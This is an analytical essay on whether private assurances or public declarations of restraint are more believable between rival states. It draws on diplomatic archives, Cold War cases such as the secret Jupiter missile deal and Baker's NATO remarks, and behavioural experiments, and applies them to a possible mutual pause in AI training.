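Katagiri and Min coded only threats. If a Soviet diplomat had privately promised to leave the access routes alone, the passage would ideally have received a low score, as would a passage about an unrelated matter. Their measure of American beliefs has the same limitation. It counts worried documents, and many weeks had none, so a reassuring message in those weeks could not have lowered the count.

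Officials also have reason to treat threats and promises differently. If American officials thought there was a one in five chance that Khrushchev would close the road to Berlin, they were sensible to write memos and prepare for an airlift. A government that saw a one in five chance that its rival was really pausing its AI programme would be reckless to pause its own. A doubtful threat can therefore cause much more activity than a doubtful promise, which may change nothing.

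The argument about noise applies more easily to promises. Suppose a president announces a pause while her ministers talk about winning the AI race and companies advertise their next models. She could tell the rival privately which of these statements represents government policy. Kennedy welcomed a confidential correspondence with Khrushchev in October 1961 for much the same reason, writing that their letters could be free of Cold War polemics. But an opportunist would take as much care to make a false promise clear as a sincere leader would with a true one.

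Secrecy may also be harder to keep at the highest level. Min warned in 2018 that direct talks between President Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un were unlikely to be truly private, and that both men would be tempted to posture. He thought lower-level officials should settle the issues behind closed doors first. This creates a difficulty for promises of restraint, because these officials may be able to explain what their government intends but have less power to ensure that it happens.

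### What British officials concluded before 1914

Trager's data come from the Confidential Print, documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. *The Inference Dataset*, an appendix to his book *Diplomacy*, covers 1855 to July 1914. It contains conclusions that people drew about the security-related behaviour and intentions of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia, based on letters, dispatches, speeches and other documents. For example, an ambassador might write that a conversation had convinced him that Austria would not mobilise. The dataset does not count a bare record of a conversation as an inference, so it measures belief more directly than a count of White House documents does.

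Sartori notes that far more of these inferences came from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons programmes or calculations of relative power. Trager concludes that military factors were not even the main basis for British officials' views. He also found, as one of his models predicts, that threats from weaker adversaries conveyed more information because those states risked more by making them.

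That finding seems to conflict with the argument by Cebul and colleagues that power makes threats more believable. Both may be true, because an unexpected threat from a weak state can change minds a great deal and still leave more doubt than a threat from a strong one. Neither shows whether British officials were more willing to believe a weak state's promise to hold back.

*Demands, Offers, and Assurances Dataset* (Trager 2017), a second appendix, is more relevant to restraint. It covers security-related demands, offers and assurances mentioned in the Confidential Print between 1900 and the outbreak of war in 1914. The senders were European great powers other than Britain, and the recipients were European great powers.

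A researcher could use these data to check whether British officials became less suspicious of the sender after each assurance, and whether the sender kept its word. But the findings that the reviewers in Maddux and colleagues discuss concern threats, large demands, support for allies and approaches to other powers. They do not show how often officials believed assurances.

The most secret assurances may also be missing from the data. If Germany promised Russia something in confidence, the promise would appear there only if the British found out and recorded it. Assurances that stayed secret may have differed from those that leaked, for instance because only a few trusted people knew about them. The British records would then be misleading about the promises that matter most to theories of secret reassurance.

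### Whether officials wrote what they thought

Sartori doubts that diplomats' papers are a reliable guide to their thinking. Diplomats wrote partly to persuade their colleagues and to make themselves or their embassies look good. They were often in a hurry and may not have known why they had reached a conclusion. Their jobs also influenced what they wrote about. People in a foreign ministry are more likely to report what they learned from diplomats, while people in the armed forces are more likely to write about weapons.

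The last objection applies directly to the finding that diplomacy mattered more than military factors, because the Foreign Office produced the Confidential Print. War Office or Admiralty papers might have given the opposite impression. An ambassador's motives could also distort the evidence on promises. An ambassador who has spent months obtaining an assurance has reason to describe it as sincere, since a worthless promise would reflect badly on him.

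Trager accepts that officials' stated reasons may be rationalisations and that what they left out may matter as much as what they wrote. In a partial defence reported by Todd Hall, another reviewer, he argues that officials had to win arguments with their colleagues, so the reasons they gave each other may have influenced policy even if they had reached their own views in some other way. This argument supports explanations of what Britain did better than it supports claims about what any individual believed. Sartori suggests checking one official's account against documents by others involved in the same events, which is easier in a case study than in a large dataset.

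Hall is concerned that the records contain only the signals that somebody noticed. If British officials ignored a friendly message because they distrusted the government that sent it, the message may not appear in the data. This is a particular problem for the study of reassurance, where failures may be common and hard to see. When officials dismiss a sincere promise, the rivalry may just continue, which is harder for historians to notice than the war that can follow a wrongly dismissed threat.

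He also asks whether the findings would hold in another period. The European great powers of the time all understood the aims, rules and expectations of diplomacy fairly well, so their diplomats had a good idea of what a carefully worded warning meant. The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, at first did not accept the same rules. International institutions have also grown enormously since 1914.

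Trager acknowledges in his book that his results depend on particular international cultures. In his reply to the reviewers, he adds that all deliberate communication requires prior shared understanding. His models require people to have certain expectations, which may come from past experience, cultural norms or knowledge of how others react emotionally. He regards such models as a proposal for one kind of social world, which researchers should compare with others.

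This is a fair reply, but it means the British evidence doesn't automatically apply to a race in AI. Two governments may not agree on what "pausing" involves. One might think the word covers only large training runs, while the other thinks it also covers improvements to existing models. The first could then keep its promise as it understood it and still seem to the second to have cheated. Private talks could reveal the misunderstanding if they included people who knew enough to ask.

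### What leaders and their intelligence services noticed

Holmes observes that much of the communication in Trager's data took place face to face. He thinks such contact may convey intentions through psychological processes that Trager's models leave out, so a diplomat's impression of someone's sincerity could conflict with the strategic logic of what was said. Yarhi-Milo found a larger role for such impressions when she examined how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions.

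*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compares three explanations of how officials judge an adversary's intentions. The first is that they look at its military capabilities and become less worried when it cuts its forces. The second is that they look at other costly behaviour, such as signing an arms control treaty or withdrawing from a foreign war. Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, which she calls selective attention, is that leaders concentrate on vivid information and on signs that fit their existing theories, while intelligence services concentrate on what they know most about, which is usually weapons.

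She tested these explanations on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. In each case she checked whether opinions changed when an explanation predicted they would, and whether officials gave the reasons it predicted. She concluded that selective attention fitted the evidence better than either alternative.

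This work is more relevant to restraint than the Berlin study because it concerns whether an adversary has benign or hostile plans rather than whether it will carry out a particular threat. The SALT II treaty, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, required both countries to reduce their strategic forces to 2,250 missiles and bombers. If officials respond to costly behaviour, the signature itself should have reassured them, whereas if they respond to capabilities, they should have waited until the weapons were gone.

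During the same years, however, the Soviet Union was modernising its forces and intervening in conflicts abroad, and it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. American officials therefore had both reassuring and worrying signs of Soviet intentions to choose from. Yarhi-Milo argues that Carter, his national security adviser Brzezinski and his secretary of state Cyrus Vance judged those intentions as selective attention predicts. The intelligence services' assessments fit both her account and the simpler explanation that the services were following changes in Soviet military power.

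Her theory implies that officials who already distrust an adversary are likely to see even a sincere concession that involves real sacrifice as a trick, or as a sign that the adversary has run out of money. If a government delayed a training run, hawks in the rival's government might say that it was short of chips and was presenting a forced delay as restraint. More trusting officials would take the same delay as confirmation of good intentions. A larger sacrifice would not necessarily lead the two groups to agree.

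Private meetings provide vivid information, an advantage unrelated to exposure or audience costs. A leader who has met her counterpart in person may give more weight to her impression of him than to data on his weapons. But a skilled liar can benefit from this as easily as an honest leader. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938, and German troops occupied Prague the following March. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not examine whether the officials she studied judged their adversaries correctly, so her evidence shows what influenced them, not what they should have believed.

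A promise of restraint may have to convince both a rival's leader and her intelligence service. A private assurance given in person might persuade the leader but not the intelligence service, which would want to know how many chips had gone into which data centres. Her advisers could then tell her that the other leader had charmed her. A government would need to provide technical evidence as well as a personal assurance to convince both.

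Yarhi-Milo's research does not settle whether a public declaration would work better than a private assurance. She excluded public statements that create audience costs because scholars usually consider them relevant to crises rather than to long-term intentions. A televised speech can also be vivid, but officials in the rival's government would know that the speaker also had to please voters.

All of her cases involve Western democracies judging non-democratic governments, because the available records from other countries were too thin. The White House papers on Berlin also record a Western democracy judging a non-democratic government, and the Confidential Print records only what the British thought. If an American president promised China a pause in AI training, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the promise, and historians have rarely been able to read their government's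 internal assessments. Those officials might pay more or less attention to a leader's manner in a meeting than the British or Americans did, and these archives give little basis for predicting which.

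## Arms restraint promised in private and in public, 1962 to 1990

The archive studies mostly measured how officials reacted to threats. In four other episodes, American leaders promised the Soviet Union restraint, so the outcomes bear directly on the choice between private assurances and public declarations. The promises concerned missiles and a possible invasion in 1962, nuclear material in 1964, biological weapons in 1969 and NATO expansion in 1990.

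### The secret assurance on missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to him privately, implying that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next day Moscow broadcast a second message, in which Khrushchev also asked the United States to remove similar missiles from Turkey. These were Jupiters, which the United States had stationed in Turkey and Italy under NATO agreements.

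Kennedy accepted the first set of terms in a letter that he released to the press. That evening, 27 October, he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to meet alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty but would need four to five months to withdraw the bases. He added that the president "can't say anything public in this regard about Turkey", because NATO had formally approved the missiles and a unilateral announcement would tear the alliance apart.

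Robert Kennedy also admitted that if the United States bombed the sites in Cuba, the Soviet Union would undoubtedly retaliate in Europe. In a commentary reprinted by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein point out that this admission weakened the American threat. They think he was trying to win Soviet cooperation. If he had only wanted to frighten Moscow, he would have had little reason to make the admission.

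Participants later disagreed about whether Robert Kennedy had made a promise. In his published memoir, Kennedy wrote that he had refused any bargain and told Dobrynin only that the president had long wanted the Jupiters out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also remembered the message as information rather than a pledge. But in 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited the memoir. He said the original diary was very explicit that the Jupiters were part of the deal.

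Khrushchev certainly wanted Kennedy to regard the assurance about Turkey as a promise. On 28 October he announced that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. In a secret letter the same day, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), he explained that he had left Turkey out of the announcement at Kennedy's request, and added that his public proposals "took into account the fact that you had agreed to resolve" the matter. This suggests that he believed the assurance, but he also had another motive for writing this, because the letter would put Kennedy's oral offer in writing.

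The assurance may not have changed Khrushchev's decision. Using Soviet records, the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that he had already told his colleagues he meant to retreat when Dobrynin's report arrived. In his memoirs, Khrushchev called the American pledge symbolic because the Jupiters were obsolete. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy expected the assurance to help Khrushchev justify the withdrawal to the Presidium, the inner circle of the Soviet leadership. A private assurance may therefore help a rival leader who has to persuade a few colleagues, even if he would have backed down without it.

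### Why Robert Kennedy returned the letter

On 30 October Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin to take Khrushchev's letter back. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported that Kennedy confirmed the understanding but refused to exchange even the most confidential letters about it. Kennedy explained that nobody could know when such a document might surface, and that it could do "irreparable harm to my political career". Earlier, on 18 October, Llewellyn Thompson, an American specialist on the Soviet Union, had recommended sending Khrushchev a written message so that he would have to answer in writing, which would avoid a "fuzzy conversation".

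This episode partly fits Yarhi-Milo's theory of shared secrets. Robert Kennedy feared exposure and told the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, that he did, and the Soviet government could have exposed him. But he also tried to reduce the Soviets' leverage over him. Moscow had no American document to publish, so it would have had to rely on Dobrynin's account, which the White House could deny. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that Robert Kennedy was also instructed to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it. Publishing the secret before the Jupiters left would therefore have given the president an excuse to keep them.

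Robert Kennedy relied mainly on his brother's record to persuade Dobrynin. Earlier that year, the president had orally promised Khrushchev that he would remove some of the roughly 5,000 American troops in Thailand, and he had kept that promise. Robert Kennedy also invited Dobrynin to check the understanding with Rusk and Thompson. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought that refusing would only weaken these assurances. He did not suggest in either his cable or his telegram that he trusted Robert Kennedy because he had the power to ruin him.

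In *Assessing Credibility*, Framel (2023) concluded that both leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 16 to 28 October 1962 found some private messages credible, even though each knew the other might be bluffing. He also found that their private messages differed little from their public statements. The private American assurance about the missiles in Turkey is an important exception, since American officials publicly denied it for decades.

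### What the secret cost

Giving up the Jupiters was a small sacrifice because they were vulnerable to attack and American submarines carrying Polaris missiles could replace them. General Lauris Norstad, the outgoing commander of US forces in Europe, still objected that removing them would weaken the country's nuclear capability. Satisfying allies was harder. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the Turkish military agreed only after the United States reversed planned cuts in military aid. The Americans also offered Turkey early delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to the port of Izmir. They removed the Jupiters from Italy too, partly to make the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous.

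The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about four weeks after the period Robert Kennedy had mentioned ended. The State Department didn't want officials to help press photographers, but it advised against stopping them from photographing trucks leaving the bases, since too much mystery would attract attention. That made it easier for the Soviet Union to see that the United States was keeping its promise.

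Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, count only nine American officials who knew of the deal at the time, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. If Kennedy had died before the missiles were removed, Johnson would have inherited a promise he knew nothing about unless one of those officials told him.

Keeping the secret meant deceiving people whose trust mattered. Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Congress that there had been no deal, and Kennedy and McNamara told the Italian prime minister the same. But Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and reported that almost everyone he spoke to believed there had been one.

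Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had privately suggested trading missiles during the crisis. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official who accused him of wanting "a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler the Sudetenland. Portside describes correspondence indicating that the official was Kennedy himself. The article helped hide that Kennedy had taken Stevenson's advice.

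Secrecy also hurt Khrushchev. He had demanded the trade in a broadcast heard around the world, but he could not announce that he had obtained it. A government that slowed its own AI programme in return for a secret promise to pause training would have the same difficulty, because its critics would see only its concession.

### The open pledge not to invade Cuba

In his published letter, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, Kennedy (1962) offered to lift the blockade and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba", but only after the United Nations had made adequate arrangements to ensure that the missiles left and that no more arrived.

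Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit inspectors, so the condition was never fully met. On 20 November, in *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) confirmed that the known missile sites no longer existed and lifted the blockade. He said there would be peace in the Caribbean if offensive weapons stayed out of the hemisphere under adequate verification and Cuba did not export "aggressive Communist purposes". Reporters twice asked him to define the pledge more precisely, and he referred them to his statement. He also reserved the right to continue political, economic and other efforts against subversion from Cuba. Khrushchev had originally asked for more, including a promise not to support anyone else who planned an invasion.

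In a letter of 11 December, which the State Department has published in part, Khrushchev wrote that he had removed the missiles "relying on your assurance" and urged Kennedy to drop his reservations and register the commitment with the United Nations. He said the Soviet Union had already shown that it was keeping its word, but the United States could not show this as clearly because its commitment was long-term. He hoped the commitment would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied that he too needed adequate assurances, and suggested leaving the details to their negotiators.

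A country that promised to pause AI training would face the difficulty that Khrushchev described. It could show once that it had dismantled a data centre, but it would have to keep proving that it had not started a forbidden training run. Each month without a detected breach would give the rival a little more evidence of compliance, but would not rule out a breach the following month.

The two promises also differed in ways that help explain why Kennedy kept one secret and made the other public. He could carry out the assurance on Turkey within months, before the secret was likely to get out, and publicity would have angered allies. The pledge on Cuba had no end date, so future presidents and their officials had to know about it. It also let Khrushchev justify his retreat publicly by claiming to have protected Cuba. Because the pledge was made in return for a Soviet withdrawal that everyone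 could see, Kennedy could present it to Americans as part of a good bargain.

The United States has not invaded Cuba since 1962. In 1970 Nixon's officials reviewed the 1962 exchange, and a memorandum described the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". That autumn they suspected the Soviet Union of building a submarine base at the Cuban port of Cienfuegos. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger reported that Dobrynin asked him whether Washington thought Moscow had violated the understanding. Kissinger called this a legalistic question but answered that he thought it had.

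Both governments still appealed to an unfinished bargain eight years and two presidents later. The published letters made this easier, because each side could quote the other's words. But the outcome does not prove that the pledge restrained anyone, because after 1962 any American president had reason to fear that an invasion would start a war with the Soviet Union.

### Matching cuts in nuclear material

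Fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium, make nuclear explosions possible. *We can't go on the way we are* (National Security Archive, 2010) traces unsuccessful American efforts to end production of these materials by treaty back to President Eisenhower. In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the United States would cut its own production, and over the next three months he tried to persuade Khrushchev to join in a further cut.

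In private messages, Johnson suggested that the United States might accept inspection, but the reply that Dobrynin delivered on 2 March did not address this. Thompson pointed out the omission as soon as he had read the reply, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. On 9 March Johnson proposed a joint announcement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode reports that three senior officials, including Bundy, were concerned when Khrushchev did not respond promptly.

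On 17 April Johnson told Khrushchev that he would make a statement on 20 April and asked whether he could mention parallel Soviet action. Khrushchev answered in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that he had already sent a reply, which Johnson had not seen when he wrote. The two leaders wanted to coordinate and had a private channel, but they still experienced silence, worry and crossed messages.

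On 20 April 1964 Johnson told newspaper executives in New York that the United States would cut plutonium output by 20 per cent and enriched uranium output by 40 per cent, counting earlier cuts. He departed from his prepared speech to add that Khrushchev was releasing a statement in Moscow with "definite commitments" (Realtime1960s, *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York*, 1964). Khrushchev declared that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce its production of uranium-235 for weapons over the next few years.

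The private exchange made it easier for both men to speak in public. Johnson knew before he spoke that he would not appear to be disarming alone, and Khrushchev could present his cut as a simultaneous decision rather than obedience to an American appeal. If Johnson had announced his cut first and then dared Khrushchev to match it, refusing might have been the easier course in Moscow. This resembles the face-saving advantage that Kurizaki attributes to private threats, except that the two leaders went public once they had agreed what to say.

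The promises remained hard to check. Neither government allowed inspectors in, and outsiders did not know how much the cut would reduce total Soviet output. A promise of a "substantial" reduction over "several years" would have been hard to enforce even with inspectors. The Soviet Union went on producing highly enriched uranium for weapons until the late 1980s, which did not in itself break a promise to make less of it. Khrushchev, who had made the promise, lost power in October 1964 and could not carry it out.

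Restraint also required little sacrifice from the United States. Its stocks were already so large that it stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons that year. This made Johnson's promise plausible, because a government has little reason to secretly make something it does not need. But for the same reason, the promise was very weak evidence of how far the United States would hold back when restraint meant giving up something it needed. A government that announced a pause in AI training while it was waiting for new chips would be giving its rival equally weak evidence.

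The messages record what each leader wanted the other to announce, but not whether either believed the other would carry out the cuts. At best, the case shows that private talks can prepare a joint public declaration. Two governments planning to pause AI training could use such talks to agree on a date and on the size of training run the pause would cover, so that neither is surprised by the other's announcement.

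### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare and confine its biological research to defensive work, such as immunisation. He did not wait for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. He also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. According to the State Department, his government hoped the decision would lead the Senate to approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons in war, and would help bring about a convention against biological weapons. The Senate approved neither treaty during his first term.

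Toxins, poisons that living things produce, fell between the categories of chemical and biological weapons, so Nixon's formal declaration could leave a rival unsure whether it covered them. Several months later, he confirmed that the United States would end its military research on toxins too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes that decision to the biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government.

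Nixon's government had already faced strong criticism of its chemical and biological weapons at home and abroad, and many of his officials thought nuclear weapons were enough of a deterrent. So he gained political credit by renouncing biological weapons and gave up little that he valued. A suspicious official in Moscow could have concluded that the speech was meant for protesters and allies. But the United States followed it with actions that others could see, destroying its biological weapons stockpile over the next few years and turning part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, over to cancer research.

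There is little documentation of how the Soviet leadership judged Nixon's announcement. A US government report from two weeks earlier, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), cites Soviet documents indicating that Moscow expected NATO to use biological weapons in a war and was preparing defences. Nixon had to overcome this belief, but the report cannot show whether he succeeded because it predates the renunciation.

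The best-known testimony comes from Ken Alibek, who became second in command of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. After emigrating in 1992, he wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and thought the Americans were just hiding their programme better. But Alibek joined in 1975, so he could describe what people in the programme believed but not what the leadership had concluded in 1969. The people in the programme also had an interest in believing their work was necessary.

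The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that American intelligence had undermined the United States' own declaration by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret biological weapons programme. If so, the private and public messages contradicted each other, and Soviet officials had a reason to trust the private one because they thought they had obtained it by spying. It remains uncertain how much these reports influenced Soviet decisions.

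The Soviet programme then grew enormously. *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the secret decision to start a second generation of weapons, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. The dates do not show whether disbelief caused the expansion. Soviet leaders may have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead, or they may have wanted the new weapons whatever the Americans did.

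The Soviet Union made a false public promise. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. It continued its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, and hid it from its own public and from other states. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible.

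This is strong evidence against relying on publicity alone. Soviet citizens did not know about the breach and had no free elections in which to punish it. The state was able to conceal the breach despite the number of people involved, contrary to what Yoder and Spaniel's argument might suggest, because it could isolate its scientists and censor its press. An equally closed government might be able to hide a large AI programme for some time, although it would also have to hide the chips and electricity.

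### What Baker told Gorbachev about NATO

In early 1990 the two German states were moving towards unification, and the Soviet Union still had several hundred thousand troops in East Germany. The American secretary of state, James Baker, wanted a united Germany to stay in NATO. On 9 February he told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that if it did, NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east". Later in the meeting he asked whether Gorbachev would prefer an independent Germany with no American troops, or one tied to NATO with assurances that the alliance's jurisdiction would not extend eastward.

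Gorbachev replied that any extension would be unacceptable. According to archive notes reproduced in Ornaverum's *Nitty Gritty*, American officials blacked out his reply when they declassified their record. Historians know it from a letter Baker wrote the next day to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Kohl gave Gorbachev a similar assurance on 10 February and left Moscow with Gorbachev's agreement that the Germans could decide for themselves whether to unite.

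President George H. W. Bush and his advisers soon abandoned Baker's wording, preferring to offer East German territory a special military status within NATO. The treaty that settled Germany's status, signed in September 1990, adopted that idea. It barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany but did not limit NATO's admission of countries further east. West Germany also gave the Soviet Union billions of marks in aid and credits. In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO.

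Scholars disagree about whether NATO's expansion broke a promise. In *NATO Expansion*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2017) describe a "cascade of assurances" about Soviet security that several Western leaders gave in 1990 and 1991. They argue that the talks concerned more than East Germany and that later Russian complaints have a basis. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson also largely agrees with the Russian complaint. He accepts that nobody wrote down a pledge against expansion, but argues that informal assurances still count in diplomacy. In his view, American officials led Moscow to expect a cooperative Europe while privately seeking one that the United States would dominate.

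The historian Mary Sarotte takes a middle position. She agrees that Baker and others raised the idea of limiting NATO but treats it as a speculative offer early in a negotiation. Gorbachev failed to get it in writing and later signed a treaty that allowed NATO to cross the old dividing line.

Mark Kramer, another historian, denies that there was any promise about Eastern Europe. He argues that the leaders were discussing East Germany, and that nobody in these negotiations raised Poland or Hungary joining NATO. Both countries still belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. BAKS (2018), the German government's academy for security policy, also disputes the National Security Archive's conclusions. It notes that the main evidence comes from Baker's talks on 9 February, and that the documents were already known.

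Gorbachev's recollections partly support each side. In a 2014 interview he said that the leaders had not discussed NATO's expansion in those years, but he also called the later expansion a violation of the spirit of the assurances he had received. This suggests that he did not think he had received a specific pledge about Poland, but that he had a broader expectation of how the West would behave.

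The main dispute is therefore over what "east" meant and whether an offer still binds a government after the parties have signed something different. Kramer has the stronger case on what Baker's sentence literally covered in February 1990, and Shifrinson on what a Soviet listener could reasonably have expected. A written text could have settled what "east" meant, but someone would have had to ask about Eastern Europe to write it.

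Robert Kennedy's promise was oral and private, as Baker's was, so the lack of a treaty does not by itself explain why Baker's failed. Kennedy's promise concerned a particular set of missiles and a period of months, and Soviet observers could see whether the bases had closed. Baker's had no end date and concerned decisions that other governments would make years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

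Baker's words also gave Moscow little leverage. American voters were unlikely to punish a president for having wanted to limit NATO in 1990, and many would approve when a later president expanded it. Exposing the assurance would have done Washington almost no harm, so it was not a shared secret in Yarhi-Milo's sense. Russia has publicised the assurance for decades without stopping NATO's expansion.

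### How the surviving record misleads

The table compares the American promises in the four cases.

| Promise | Channel | Could Moscow check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Jupiters from Turkey | Private | Yes | Kept, about four weeks late |
| Not invade Cuba | Public, with conditions | Yes, but never finally | No invasion |
| Cut fissile production | Public, after private talks | Only in part | Weapons uranium production ended in 1964 |
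| End biological weapons programme | Public | Only in part | Stockpile destroyed, but Soviet programme grew |
| Not extend NATO's jurisdiction | Private | Yes | Content disputed, alliance expanded |

Neither channel was reliably better. The clearest success and the most disputed promise were both private. Promises seem to have fared better when they were specific and the other side could see the result. But five promises are too few to separate the effects of these features from the effect of the channel, and a historian could easily choose five others. In two of the four cases, leaders used both channels, so nobody can say what either would have achieved alone. The same democracy made all five promises to the same rival.

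A state may keep a promise that its rival doubted. Khrushchev could accept Kennedy's assurance as a helpful excuse without being sure of it, and the Soviet Union could doubt Nixon's renunciation even though the United States did close its programme. For a government considering whether to promise a pause in AI training, the rival's belief matters more, because the government wants the rival to slow down before seeing a year of compliance.

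The known cases may also be a misleading sample of secret assurances. Suppose that governments made 20, kept 10 and broke 10. Because the injured party often complains about a broken promise, historians might learn of eight broken assurances but only three kept ones. Eight of the 11 known assurances, or 73 per cent, would then be broken, although the true figure is half. Broken assurances could instead be underrepresented if retired officials boasted about their successes or if rivals never noticed many of the breaches.

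The Jupiter deal shows how easily a successful assurance can stay hidden. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) notes that the ten letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev in its collection never mention it. American participants did not fully acknowledge the deal until January 1989, more than 25 years after the last Jupiter in Turkey came down, at a conference that the new openness in Moscow had made possible. The National Security Archive (2014) complained that the Pentagon was still withholding information about the trade 25 years later. If the Soviet Union had stayed closed and Sorensen had kept silent, historians might still describe Khrushchev's withdrawal as a response to American threats and a public pledge.

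## Experiments on who believes promises and how secrecy is judged

Leaders choose to make a promise privately or publicly for reasons that may also affect whether they keep it, so we cannot isolate the effect of that choice from history alone. An experiment could isolate it by giving everyone the same promise of restraint and randomly telling some people that a government made it privately and others that it made it publicly. None of the experiments below makes this comparison. They test separate parts of the arguments, such as what makes people believe an assurance and how harshly voters judge a government that kept a secret from them.

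### What makes an assurance believable

In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 American adults to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Experts in the scenario took the threat to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

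The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether respondents read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows the effect of each change. "Belief in the assurance" means confidence that China would leave American forces alone if the United States gave up the islands.

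| What respondents judged | China stronger | China kept its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the assurance (0 to 4) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Belief in the threat (0 to 4) | +0.40 | No detectable effect |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

As the theory predicted, greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so. A record of restraint more than restored belief in the assurance, and it did not weaken the threat. But the effects were modest. On a scale where 2 means "as likely as not", average belief in the assurance was 1.72 when China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 when it had kept the agreement, so the typical respondent was undecided even after five years of good behaviour.

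The experiment compared a good record with a bad one, so it does not show how people judge a state with no record, such as a rival at the start of an AI race. The Chinese leader's words were the same in every version, so the results also do not show whether people judge public and private assurances differently. Cebul and colleagues list public statements among the factors that researchers should test next.

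Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, studied restraint with no demand attached. They paid 321 people, mostly undergraduates, to play a game based on Andrew Kydd's model of the security dilemma, in which states that only want to be safe end up competing because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions.

The researchers paired players at random and made each one either benign or hostile. In the second of two rounds, a benign player earned the most, one dollar, if both cooperated. A hostile player earned 67 cents if both cooperated but a dollar by exploiting a partner who cooperated. A player who cooperated when the partner did not got nothing. Benign and hostile players resemble sincere and opportunist states. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first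 round had the same structure, but its payoffs ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second.

Kydd argued that benign players can always identify each other if the first round has the right stakes. If the stakes are too low, hostile players will cooperate to win their partner's trust and exploit it later. If they are too high, benign players will not take the risk. At intermediate stakes, only benign players should cooperate.

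The experiment supported this reasoning, but the effect was much weaker than the model predicts. At the lowest stakes, benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, not much more than their share of all players. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of benign players most often cooperated in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes, but even then they did so just over 40 per cent of the time. The model predicts that they will always cooperate then in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust that the researchers used.

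Initial trust mattered more than Kydd expected. When players thought their partner was probably benign, benign pairs cooperated up to 54 per cent of the time. When they thought their partner was probably hostile, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes. Some of the caution was a mistake. In one high-trust version, benign players earned an average of 91 cents if they cooperated in the first round and 65 cents if they defected. When cooperation made sense, benign players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

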